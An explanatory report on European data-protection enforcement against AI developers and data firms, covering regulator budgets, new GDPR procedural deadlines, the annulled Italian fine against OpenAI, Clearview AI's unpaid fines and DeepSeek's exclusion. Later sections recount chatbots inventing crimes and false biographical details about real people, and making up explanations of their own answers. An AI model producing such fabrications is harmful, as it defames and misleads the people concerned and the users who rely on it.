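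The companies the DPC supervises have far more money than it does. Norway's decision on Xandr implied that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, has a worldwide turnover of more than €225 billion a year, over 7,000 times the DPC's budget. That comparison exaggerates the mismatch, because Microsoft spends very little of its turnover on arguing with regulators. A closer comparison is the more than €8 billion that Meta says it has spent on privacy, which would pay for the DPC for about 270 years, although much of that money must have gone into engineering.

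The DPC made this argument to its own government in 2025, when it asked for about €10 million more for the following year. It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for just one EU law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. It also wanted to counter what it called an "unfair" narrative that it was soft on large technology companies. The government promised an extra €3 million. But money had not always been the obstacle. The DPC had underspent its budget in earlier years, and in 2025 the public expenditure department told it to pause recruitment for several weeks (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025)).

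The Dutch authority had a larger budget than the DPC in 2023, almost €37 million, although far fewer of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in the Netherlands. noyb cites the Dutch authority as evidence that a lack of money is a poor excuse for weak enforcement. Its budget grew by 62 per cent between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines, and in 2023 it imposed only €1.98 million in fines. This is a reasonable challenge to authorities that promise more decisions in return for more money. But fines are a narrow measure of their work, and even the quickest Irish case in the table above took almost three years, so a lawyer hired in 2022 might not have finished a case of that size by 2024.

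The German state of Baden-Württemberg plans to cut 40 per cent of the posts at its data protection authority. Its commissioner, Tobias Keber, says this would break EU law and severely weaken people's right to complain (Scheibchen, 2026, *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen*). The GDPR requires governments to give their authorities the staff and money they need, but it sets no minimum, so a government can argue about how much is enough.

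Technical knowledge is harder to measure than staff numbers. In 2025 the DPC advertised for technologists at two levels of seniority, as well as for specialist lawyers. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, draws on five years of supervising AI products and covers topics including transparency, the legal basis for using data, the right to object, and children. A regulator can become expert in all of these without being able to test whether a frontier model is dangerous, which the GDPR doesn't require it to do. Complainants can fill some gaps themselves, as the Norwegian Consumer Council did when it supported its complaint about Grindr with technical tests.

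The DPC also does much of its work with technology companies outside formal inquiries. In 2025 it recorded 352 supervisory engagements directly with them, 200 of which it initiated. Such talks led LinkedIn to narrow its AI training data before training began. They are quicker than an inquiry and involve no fine to appeal against, but they happen in private and complainants have no part in them.

### Deadlines from April 2027

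The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules to the GDPR. It applies from 2 April 2027. A normal investigation should take no more than 15 months, and the lead authority can extend this by up to 12 months if the case is complex. Straightforward cases can go through a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets the same admissibility test for complaints in every country and gives both the complainant and the company a right to be heard, as eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* explains.

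In complex cases the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues early on. This could prevent a repeat of the Facebook case, in which other authorities objected to the DPC's approach only after it had spent years on a draft.

The deadlines cover only part of a case. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the 12 months in the simpler procedure run from when the lead authority confirms that the case belongs to it until it sends its draft decision to the other authorities. They do not cover the objections that follow or any dispute before the EDPB, and the regulation sets no time limit for the courts. If a 27-month limit had applied to the Facebook complaint of May 2018, the DPC would have had to send the other authorities a draft in the second half of 2020 instead of 2021, but Meta would still be appealing. The limits apply only to new cases, so they will not help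 with any of noyb's 408 pending ones.

Campaigners are divided between relief and disappointment. In *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi acknowledged some improvements but warned that the final text could entrench old problems and create new ones. For large companies, the complex cases, which matter most, will most likely take the extension routinely.

Even 15 months is a long time in AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If the trend held, the growth during an investigation would be

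2^(15 / 3.6) ≈ 18 times over 15 months

2^(27 / 3.6) ≈ 180 times over 27 months

METR estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. An 18-fold increase would take that to about 12 working weeks, and a 180-fold increase to roughly two and a half working years. The trend may not last, and because METR's tasks are largely about software, these figures don't mean that a model would become 18 times more capable in general, or 18 times more dangerous. But they suggest that by the time a regulator finishes examining a model, the developer will often have replaced it with a much stronger one.

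How much a delay matters depends on the complaint. A late decision on whether developers need consent to train on people's posts is still useful, because the same question arises with each new model. But a complaint that a particular chatbot gives dangerous answers loses most of its value if the decision arrives several models later.

### Ways round a slow regulator

A complainant can sue an authority that fails to act. Schrems's first case against the DPC challenged its refusal to investigate Facebook's data transfers. It led to the fall of Safe Harbor, but the case is unusual.

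noyb took the DPC to court in 2023, arguing that the regulator had left several issues uninvestigated in the forced-consent complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The DPC opposed the case on every point. In January 2025 noyb withdrew it before trial and agreed to pay part of the DPC's costs. Less than two weeks later, the DPC lost its separate case against the EDPB and had to investigate further. Pressure from other regulators thus achieved more than noyb's own lawsuit, at least on the use of sensitive data.

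Private individuals have also fared badly. A Mr Nowak complained to the DPC in 2010 that an accountancy body had refused to let him see his exam scripts. A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice eventually helped him get his script, but he then argued that the DPC had ignored five other issues. He lost in three Irish courts between 2023 and 2025, and the last ordered him to pay the DPC's costs. At the end of 2025 he was asking the Supreme Court to hear his appeal. Winning might not have brought him much, because a court that finds an authority too slow will normally order it to proceed, which leaves the complainant waiting for the same regulator again.

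Suing the company avoids this problem. noyb is trying this in Austria with a representative action against CRIF, a credit agency. In March 2021, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that the address publisher AZ Direct was selling CRIF data about millions of people. AZ Direct had collected the data for marketing, but CRIF used it to rate people's creditworthiness. The GDPR generally forbids companies to reuse data for an unrelated purpose. noyb won before the authority and the Federal Administrative Court, but says that both companies refused to comply with the decisions.

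On 9 June 2026 noyb therefore sued CRIF for an injunction. It also said it would file a claim for compensation on behalf of many people in the second half of the year, and Schrems told journalists that those who joined would run no financial risk (News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026)). So noyb, or whoever finances the case, would bear the costs of losing.

The case grew stronger before its first hearing. In August the Austrian Supreme Court held, in several separate cases brought by other people, that CRIF's collection of data from address publishers was unlawful. By September noyb was inviting people to sign up for the compensation claim, as its *CRIF hat in Österreich unrechtmäßig Daten von Millionen Menschen gesammelt* describes.

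CRIF is a fairly favourable target for a first attempt, because noyb had already won twice on the main legal point and could sue in its home city. Even so, more than five years passed between the complaint and the lawsuit. noyb could bring a representative action against an AI developer sooner, because it doesn't have to complain to a regulator first, but it would then have to prove the breach itself.

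noyb is preparing a similar action against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In August 2026 it sent SCHUFA a formal demand to stop, announced an injunction claim and opened a list for people interested in a class action (noyb's *‘Shadow database’ scandal*). That dispute is closer to the ones about AI training, because it concerns whether SCHUFA may keep old credit data and use it for its models. If a court ordered the agency to delete the data, it might also have to decide what should happen to the models.

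## What happens when the developer is in another country?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so Europeans who complain about them are usually asking a regulator to act against a company based somewhere else. Such a complaint can fail because the law doesn't cover the company, because another authority has the right to decide the case, or because nobody can enforce the decision where the company keeps its money. The GDPR applies quite broadly to foreign companies, and the other two problems have been bigger obstacles. A court overturned Italy's fine against OpenAI because it held that Ireland had jurisdiction. Several regulators have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI and collected nothing.

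### Which law applies and which authority can act

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to companies that process personal data as part of the work of an office or subsidiary in the EU. It also applies to companies with no EU office if they offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American developer that opens a chatbot to Italians must therefore comply from the first day. It must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom users and authorities can contact, but the representative does not have to pay the developer's fines.

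The one-stop-shop is only for companies with an EU establishment. A company without one has no lead authority, so each country's authority can investigate it there. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) gave this as a reason for OpenAI to open an office in Dublin. The company had already had disputes with the Italian and Spanish authorities, and someone had just filed a complaint about it in Poland. Several of the nine jobs it was advertising in Dublin were for lawyers, privacy staff and policy specialists.

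### How Italy lost its fine against OpenAI

Italy's Garante opened its case on its own initiative after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The Garante's emergency order of March 2023 led to the changes in ChatGPT described earlier, and OpenAI did not ask the court to undo them. The later fine failed because of the order of events.

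| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no establishment in the EU |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug lets some users see the titles of other people's conversations |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine |
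| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | The Court of Rome suspends the fine in return for a guarantee covering all of it |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the Garante's decision |

The Garante had found that OpenAI trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, informed people badly, had no age checks and failed to report the bug as a data breach. OpenAI had also not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) considered only the first, that the Garante was no longer the right authority, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI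 had broken the law.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The judge, Damiana Colla, turned to a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case passes to the authority in the country of the new establishment unless the original authority has already made its final decision. The opinion is not binding, but she treated it as authoritative. She found that the Garante had been entitled to open its proceedings in January 2024, but should have transferred them to the DPC three weeks later, when the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary.

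The Garante argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones that ended before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for this division. The EDPB had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing breaches, so it had not excluded finished ones. She also thought the division would cause uncertainty, because a court would have to examine the breaches before it knew which authority could judge them. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI over the same conduct had already passed their files to the DPC.

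The judge considered the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop-shop: purely local cases, urgent measures, and cases the lead authority declines to handle. None applied, but her ruling leaves the power to take urgent measures intact.

Christakis and Monga (2026) object in *Establish, Then Escape* that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority has power over a company because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it launched ChatGPT. A company has 72 hours to report a data breach after learning of it. If OpenAI learned of the bug in the ChatGPT data breach on the day it occurred, the deadline passed the day before OpenAI Ireland existed. If the DPC can't act on the failure to report the breach and the Garante isn't allowed to, no authority can.

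Christakis and Monga also worry that other companies will copy the sequence. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before one of the authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and all the other pending cases.

There is a good case for the court's view as well. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that the file "merely changes hands" and that the DPC will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The EDPB's opinion supports this. The EDPB expects the new lead authority to continue the proceedings, which would make little sense if that authority had to ignore everything that happened before it took over. A fixed cut-off is also easy to apply and reduces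 the risk that two authorities claim the same case. The EDPB also supported it because an authority is more likely to be able to enforce its decision, particularly against a foreign company, if the company has an establishment in the authority's country when it decides.

The judge probably read the opinion correctly, but an opinion can't give the DPC a power that it lacks under the GDPR. Christakis and Monga are right that the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the DPC has the power at issue here. Until the DPC tries to act on the launch period, the gap they describe is a risk, not an established fact. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that no other European authority had published a final decision on that period, so the annulment left OpenAI with no penalty for it.

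Copying OpenAI would also take some effort. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that registering a company isn't enough, because an establishment must carry on real activity through stable arrangements. Almost 11 months passed between OpenAI Ireland's creation and its recognition. A regulator could defeat the tactic by reaching a final decision within that time, but the Garante took 19 months from its emergency order to its fine.

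The Garante could appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court. It said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the lower court's reasons for annulling the fine, which became public on 28 May. In late November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* still ended with the annulment, though the tracker may have missed an appeal.

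### Clearview AI's European fines

Clearview, based in New York, runs a search engine for faces. It copies photographs from public websites and social media, and its software turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020.

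In May 2021 Privacy International, noyb, the Greek group Homo Digitalis and the Italian Hermes Center filed coordinated complaints against Clearview in five countries. All five authorities ruled against the company, as did the Dutch authority, which had received none of these complaints.

| Authority | Year | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7,552,800 |
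| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Austria | 2023 | No fine, but an order to delete the complainant's data |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The non-profits can take credit for much of this, but not for the British case. The UK's ICO had opened a joint investigation with its Australian counterpart in July 2020, ten months before the non-profits complained.

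Clearview AI's fines in Europe come to about €100 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Clearview has not paid them, and it has largely ignored the bans on handling Europeans' data that came with several of them. It appealed only in the UK and left most of the other decisions uncontested, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. When the Dutch data protection authority fined it, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

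The British appeal concerns whether the law applies to Clearview at all. The company had stopped offering its service to British organisations by the time it was fined, but it still held photographs of people in the UK and sold searches to police forces and government agencies elsewhere. In October 2023 a first-tier tribunal accepted that this was close enough to monitoring people in the UK to fall within the law's territorial reach. But it allowed Clearview's appeal because it considered the activities of foreign governments to be outside the GDPR's subject matter.

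In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on three of the ICO's four grounds. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview's own processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and serving foreign law enforcement does not put the company beyond the reach of UK data protection law. The ruling helps regulators well beyond facial recognition, because a company can't avoid the law merely by leaving the monitoring to its customers. It would help less against a foreign developer that trained a model on Europeans' web pages and never offered the model in Europe, because collecting text for training is not obviously monitoring anyone.

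The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). Clearview then got permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for the week of 19 October 2026, with Privacy International intervening (Crane, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the ICO wins, a tribunal will still have to consider the fine, more than four years after the ICO imposed it.

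Clearview told the Court of Appeal that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The second claim is surprising because Clearview has ignored similar orders from other countries. Perhaps it expects its customers to care more about a British court's judgment than about a regulator's decision. It may also be unable to tell which faces in its database belong to people in Britain.

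On 28 October 2025 noyb tried to put personal pressure on Clearview's managers by filing a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors. It filed the complaint under section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which allows up to a year in prison for certain deliberate misuses of personal data. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face jail. PPC Land's headline prematurely refers to "charges", but noyb can only ask prosecutors to investigate, and they decide whether to charge anyone. The United States is unlikely to extradite its citizens over conduct that may not be a crime there. But an executive under investigation might avoid travelling to Europe, and an investor might ask about the case before buying shares.

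### Why foreign courts seldom collect fines

Clearview can ignore European fines because American courts do not collect them. In 1825 John Marshall, the US chief justice, wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court held that whether a law is penal depends on whether its purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate a private person. A GDPR fine is penal under that test. New York, where Clearview is based, also expressly excludes fines and penalties from its statute on recognising foreign money judgments.

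The reasoning is that a fine is an act of government, so a judge who collected one for another country would be helping a foreign government use its power over local residents, who had no vote on its laws. Judges would also have to decide which governments deserved their help, and they prefer to leave that to diplomats. The rule is clearly useful when a dictatorship has fined an American newspaper for criticising it. Governments can agree by treaty to collect each other's penalties, but no treaty obliges American courts to collect GDPR fines.

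Compensation differs from a fine, at least in principle, because it is a private claim. If an Austrian court ordered Clearview to pay damages to an Austrian woman, she could ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Clearview would probably argue that the Austrian court had no jurisdiction over it, and she might lose. Even so, a judgment in a representative action for many consumers could be easier to enforce abroad than a far larger fine.

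Collecting the fines might not have achieved much anyway. An American court accepted an estimate that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, so €100 million would be around half of the company's value. The mediator in an American lawsuit said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. A regulator that enforced its fine might bankrupt Clearview, and somebody else could then try to buy the database.

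### The American cases against Clearview

Clearview could not ignore an American court so easily. On 28 May 2020 the ACLU, its Illinois branch and four other non-profits sued it in Chicago under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's faceprint. In August 2021 the court refused to dismiss the case. The parties then settled, and on 11 May 2022 the judge signed an order that made the main terms binding.

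The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, with narrow exceptions that BIPA allows. It also bars Clearview from serving state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview must let Illinois residents block their faces from search results and pay $50,000 to advertise this option. The settlement changes what Clearview sells and to whom, including outside Illinois, the state whose law the non-profits used.

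The settlement is much weaker on the data itself. Clearview agreed to delete the face measurements it had made before it stopped serving private customers, but the agreement allows it to make them again while it works only for government. The non-profits acknowledged that it would do so or already had. They had asked the court to make Clearview delete Illinois residents' face measurements and stop taking new ones without consent. The agreement places no limit on work for federal agencies, and the ban on serving the Illinois police ends in May 2027.

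The ACLU and its partners also weren't solely responsible for ending Clearview's sales to private companies. Clearview had promised to stop them in early May 2020, about three weeks before the ACLU sued, while it was defending itself against a class action by private individuals. Clearview could have withdrawn this voluntary promise when the pressure eased. The non-profits' settlement turned it into a permanent order that they can enforce in court. The Seventh Circuit noted in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that Clearview had served only government agencies and their contractors since that settlement, at the latest.

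The private class actions have achieved less. Eleven lawsuits became a single case in Chicago on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Because Clearview had so little cash, the lawyers negotiated a settlement that would give the class the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake, worth about $52 million on the January 2024 valuation, if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement was approved. The settlement did not require Clearview to change anything about its business.

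All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Public Citizen, a US non-profit, objected on behalf of two class members and appealed after the district court approved the settlement in March 2025. It argued that the settlement made people's compensation depend on the growth of the business they were complaining about.

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set aside the approval for the narrower reason that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people covered solely by the nationwide claim. Those people would have received one share of the settlement each, while people in Illinois would have received ten and people in California, New York and Virginia five. The judges did not object in principle to paying a class in company equity or to a settlement without an injunction. The ACLU's order had already weakened the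 class's best claims for an injunction, and Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model. The case went back to the district court, and the parties may negotiate a similar deal with better representation.

New state privacy laws have also had some effect. According to the Seventh Circuit, Clearview extended its opt-out to residents of California and Virginia when those states' laws required it. Of all the legal actions against Clearview, the ACLU's has most clearly changed the company's conduct, mainly by limiting its customers. That case led to an order that a US court can enforce. The European complaints led to €100 million in fines but, so far, no comparable change.

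### Exclusion from a market

A regulator that can't collect a fine may still keep the company out of its country. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this to DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. In a review of the year's work, the Garante (2026) noted that people had downloaded the app millions of times within a few days.

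DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the Garante's order. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market". The Garante needed only a few days to act and had no fine to collect in China.

Excluding a developer from a market works best when the company wants to come back. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of its suspension in Italy. In South Korea, DeepSeek stopped new downloads in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. It appointed a local representative, changed its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in late April. DeepSeek stayed out of Italy, so the order there protected Italians from the service without improving it for anyone else. The threat of exclusion gives Clearview no reason to change, because it has no European sales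 to lose.

A ban on an app also leaves people other ways to use the model. Users can hide their location, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run the models themselves. An Italian company can run one on its own servers without sending any data to China. That addresses the Garante's worry about where Italians' data goes, but it would do little to reassure a regulator that thought the model itself was dangerous.

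Authorities can get further by acting against businesses within their reach. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app as illegal content to Apple and Google, a report which EU law obliged both companies to assess. Authorities can also act against a developer's customers. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview. The police could hardly ignore the fine, and a few such decisions would put off most public buyers in Europe.

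Unlike Clearview, the largest American developers have European subsidiaries, staff, paying customers and plans to grow, so they can't ignore a European fine. OpenAI had to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million before the Court of Rome would suspend its fine, and it did so. With these companies, the main obstacles are appeals and the choice of authority. Collecting the fine becomes the main problem with smaller firms and with developers that serve Europe entirely from abroad.

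### The complaints against Scale AI

noyb's October 2026 complaints about the surveillance of workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform will test these rules on a company that supplies AI developers. Scale AI is an American firm that sells training data and human feedback on models' answers, and it reportedly has no base in the EU.

The allegation of surveillance matters for jurisdiction as well as the merits. EDPB guidelines suggest that a foreign employer doesn't come under the GDPR just because it manages and pays staff who live in the EU, since that isn't offering them a service. Scale AI could make that argument, although Outlier's workers might reply that a platform for finding work is a service. If the company's software records what people do on their computers in the EU, noyb can rely on the rule about monitoring behaviour instead.

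Scale AI has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so each authority that received a complaint can decide it without waiting for a draft decision from the Irish authority. This could make the cases much faster than noyb's complaints against Meta. But Scale AI might open a European office while the cases are pending and ask for them to be moved to that country, as happened with OpenAI. If other courts follow the Court of Rome, the complainants would then have to start again with a new authority, perhaps one with a long queue.

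A fine could go unpaid, as Clearview's did. But the authorities have more influence over Scale AI than over Clearview, because Scale AI needs workers in Europe, especially for tasks in European languages. Some of its customers also have large European operations. Meta, which bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025, does not have to pay its fines as a minority shareholder, but would have good reason to ask how its supplier had obtained the data. An order to stop monitoring workers in a particular country would probably be more effective than a fine. Scale AI would have to change the software there, stop using those workers, or openly defy the regulator while supplying customers that can't risk doing the same.

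## Can legal claims about false statements make chatbots more reliable?

People who complain about a chatbot's false statements can sometimes get the developer to suppress those statements, but there is little sign that complaints have made chatbots more accurate in general. European regulators have yet to decide the main cases, and no court has ordered a developer to change its product in the best-known American lawsuits.

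### Why a model's errors are hard to correct

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors about them corrected, and Article 15 lets them find out what data a company holds about them and where it came from. EU law has required accuracy since 1995, when companies usually kept personal data in files or databases. If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, a clerk can find the entry and change it.

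A language model has no entry for a person's date of birth. It calculates how likely each possible next word is from the text so far, picks one and repeats the process. Training sets the billions of weights that determine these probabilities, and no single weight contains anybody's birthday. The model will probably get the date right if the training data mentioned it often. If the data mentioned it once or never, the model may still produce a date, because a date normally follows "was born on", and the reader can't tell that answer from one the data supports.

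### Three complaints against OpenAI

Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography in early 2023. The answer gave a wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with articles he had not written. On 27 March he asked OpenAI to correct the paper's details and disclose the data it held about him. OpenAI first treated the request as settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. In April it wrote that "we are unable to change the information in the statement you have flagged" and offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name.

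In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, filed in August 2023, Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski (2023), asked the Polish data protection authority to make OpenAI give Olejnik access to his personal data, correct it, and hand over its assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks. Part of the evidence is weak. When Olejnik asked ChatGPT how it had worked out that he was a man, its reply mentioned photographs and biographical sources. Gawronski treats this reply as a description of what the system had done, but a language model can make up an explanation of its own answer just as it can make up a biography.

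Poland's data protection authority, UODO, expected a difficult case because OpenAI was outside the EU and the technology was new (UODO, *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR*, 2023). In May 2025 its president said a decision would come within weeks (Newman, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, 2025). No decision appears to have followed.

noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) asked the authority to investigate, order a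 proper answer to his access request and impose a fine.

The complaint led OpenAI to reply to Schrems's access request in June 2024, after the Austrian authority had tried to arrange a settlement in May, but noyb considered the reply incomplete, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The case then went to Ireland, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026, about two and a half years after noyb filed it.

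The third complaint concerned a much more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It said he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering two of his sons and trying to kill the third. ChatGPT had invented the crimes, but it had his home town and the number of his sons right. He wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) asked for an order that OpenAI "delete the defamatory output" and fine-tune its model (train it further) to give accurate results about Holmen. noyb also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's response that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. By the end of June 2025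 this case had moved to Ireland as well, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026.

### What a developer can change

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Block the person's name | Stops answers about that person | The model is the same, and users lose true information too |
| Filter certain statements | Stops a known falsehood | A reworded version may get through |
| Add web search | Lets the model read current pages about the person | The pages or the summary may be wrong, and the old answer may return when search is off |
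| Fine-tune or edit the model | Makes the right answer more likely | Differently worded questions may still bring out the error, and unrelated answers may change |
| Retrain without certain documents | Removes what the model learned from them | The new model can still invent facts |
| Train the model to admit uncertainty | Reduces false statements about everyone | Users lose some correct answers, and confident mistakes continue |

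OpenAI offered Olejnik and Schrems blocking, the bluntest of these methods. It also introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* points out that the form can limit the damage but does not solve the underlying problem. Blocking may suit a private person who would rather not appear in a chatbot at all, but it works badly for researchers and politicians, whom people have good reasons to look up.

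Web search seems to have stopped ChatGPT from describing Holmen as a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that the false claim stopped appearing once OpenAI had added search, before noyb filed the complaint. noyb still worries that the story may remain in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default, so the story could have entered a later model, and noyb argues that nobody could be certain of erasing it without retraining the whole model.

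Even retraining might not help much. Unlike the song lyrics in the Munich copyright case, the murders ChatGPT attributed to Holmen were probably not in OpenAI's training data. If the model made them up, there was no document to delete, and a retrained model could make up something else about him. It could also make false claims about other people, whom an order about Holmen would not protect. noyb came closer to a general remedy in the birthday case, where it objected that ChatGPT kept giving dates instead of telling users that it lacked the information.

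### Defamation cases

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation. Private individuals and businesses brought the American cases below, and Campact, a German campaign group, brought the Hamburg case.

| Case | Statement the claimant objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused him of embezzling from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Settlement, August 2025 |
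| Starbuck v. Google | He faced accusations of sexual assault | Google failed to end the case, July 2026 |
| Wolf River v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company | Back in state court, January 2026 |
| Campact v. xAI | Taxpayers funded the group | Interim injunction, September 2025 |

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about him. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included an embezzlement accusation against Walters that was not in the document. It also wrongly described him as a group's finance chief, a post he had never held. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such cases, lists the main reasons he lost. Riehl had not believed the summary, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also couldn't prove that OpenAI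 had been negligent or that he had suffered any harm.

Holmen would have faced a similar difficulty in a defamation suit, which normally requires that a statement reach a third person. His complaint doesn't claim that anyone else had seen the answer, only that it could hurt him if it spread in his community. The GDPR's accuracy rule doesn't require a third person to have seen the error, so data protection law is the better choice for someone who finds one before it has done any damage.

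The conservative activist Robby Starbuck got further with Meta, which made him an adviser on political bias and false statements in its AI as part of a settlement. Any payment is secret. Such advice could in principle improve answers about many people, but no published measurement shows that it has. An adviser focused mainly on political bias may also do little to prevent fabrications unrelated to politics, such as the invented murder in Trondheim.

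His case against Google is still open. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) covers the July ruling, which let the case continue without deciding whether Google was liable. An American public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual attempt to prove this with what a Google chatbot allegedly wrote about Google. The objection to Olejnik's evidence applies here too, because a chatbot can make up a confession. Internal emails and test results obtained in discovery would be much better evidence.

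Wolf River Electric, a solar company, may find it easier to prove a loss. It claims that Google's false statements cost it $24.7 million in 2024. The statement about the attorney general appeared in an AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, so access to the web does not prevent such errors. A federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it. 蕃新聞 had found no ruling on the defamation claim by mid-November 2026.

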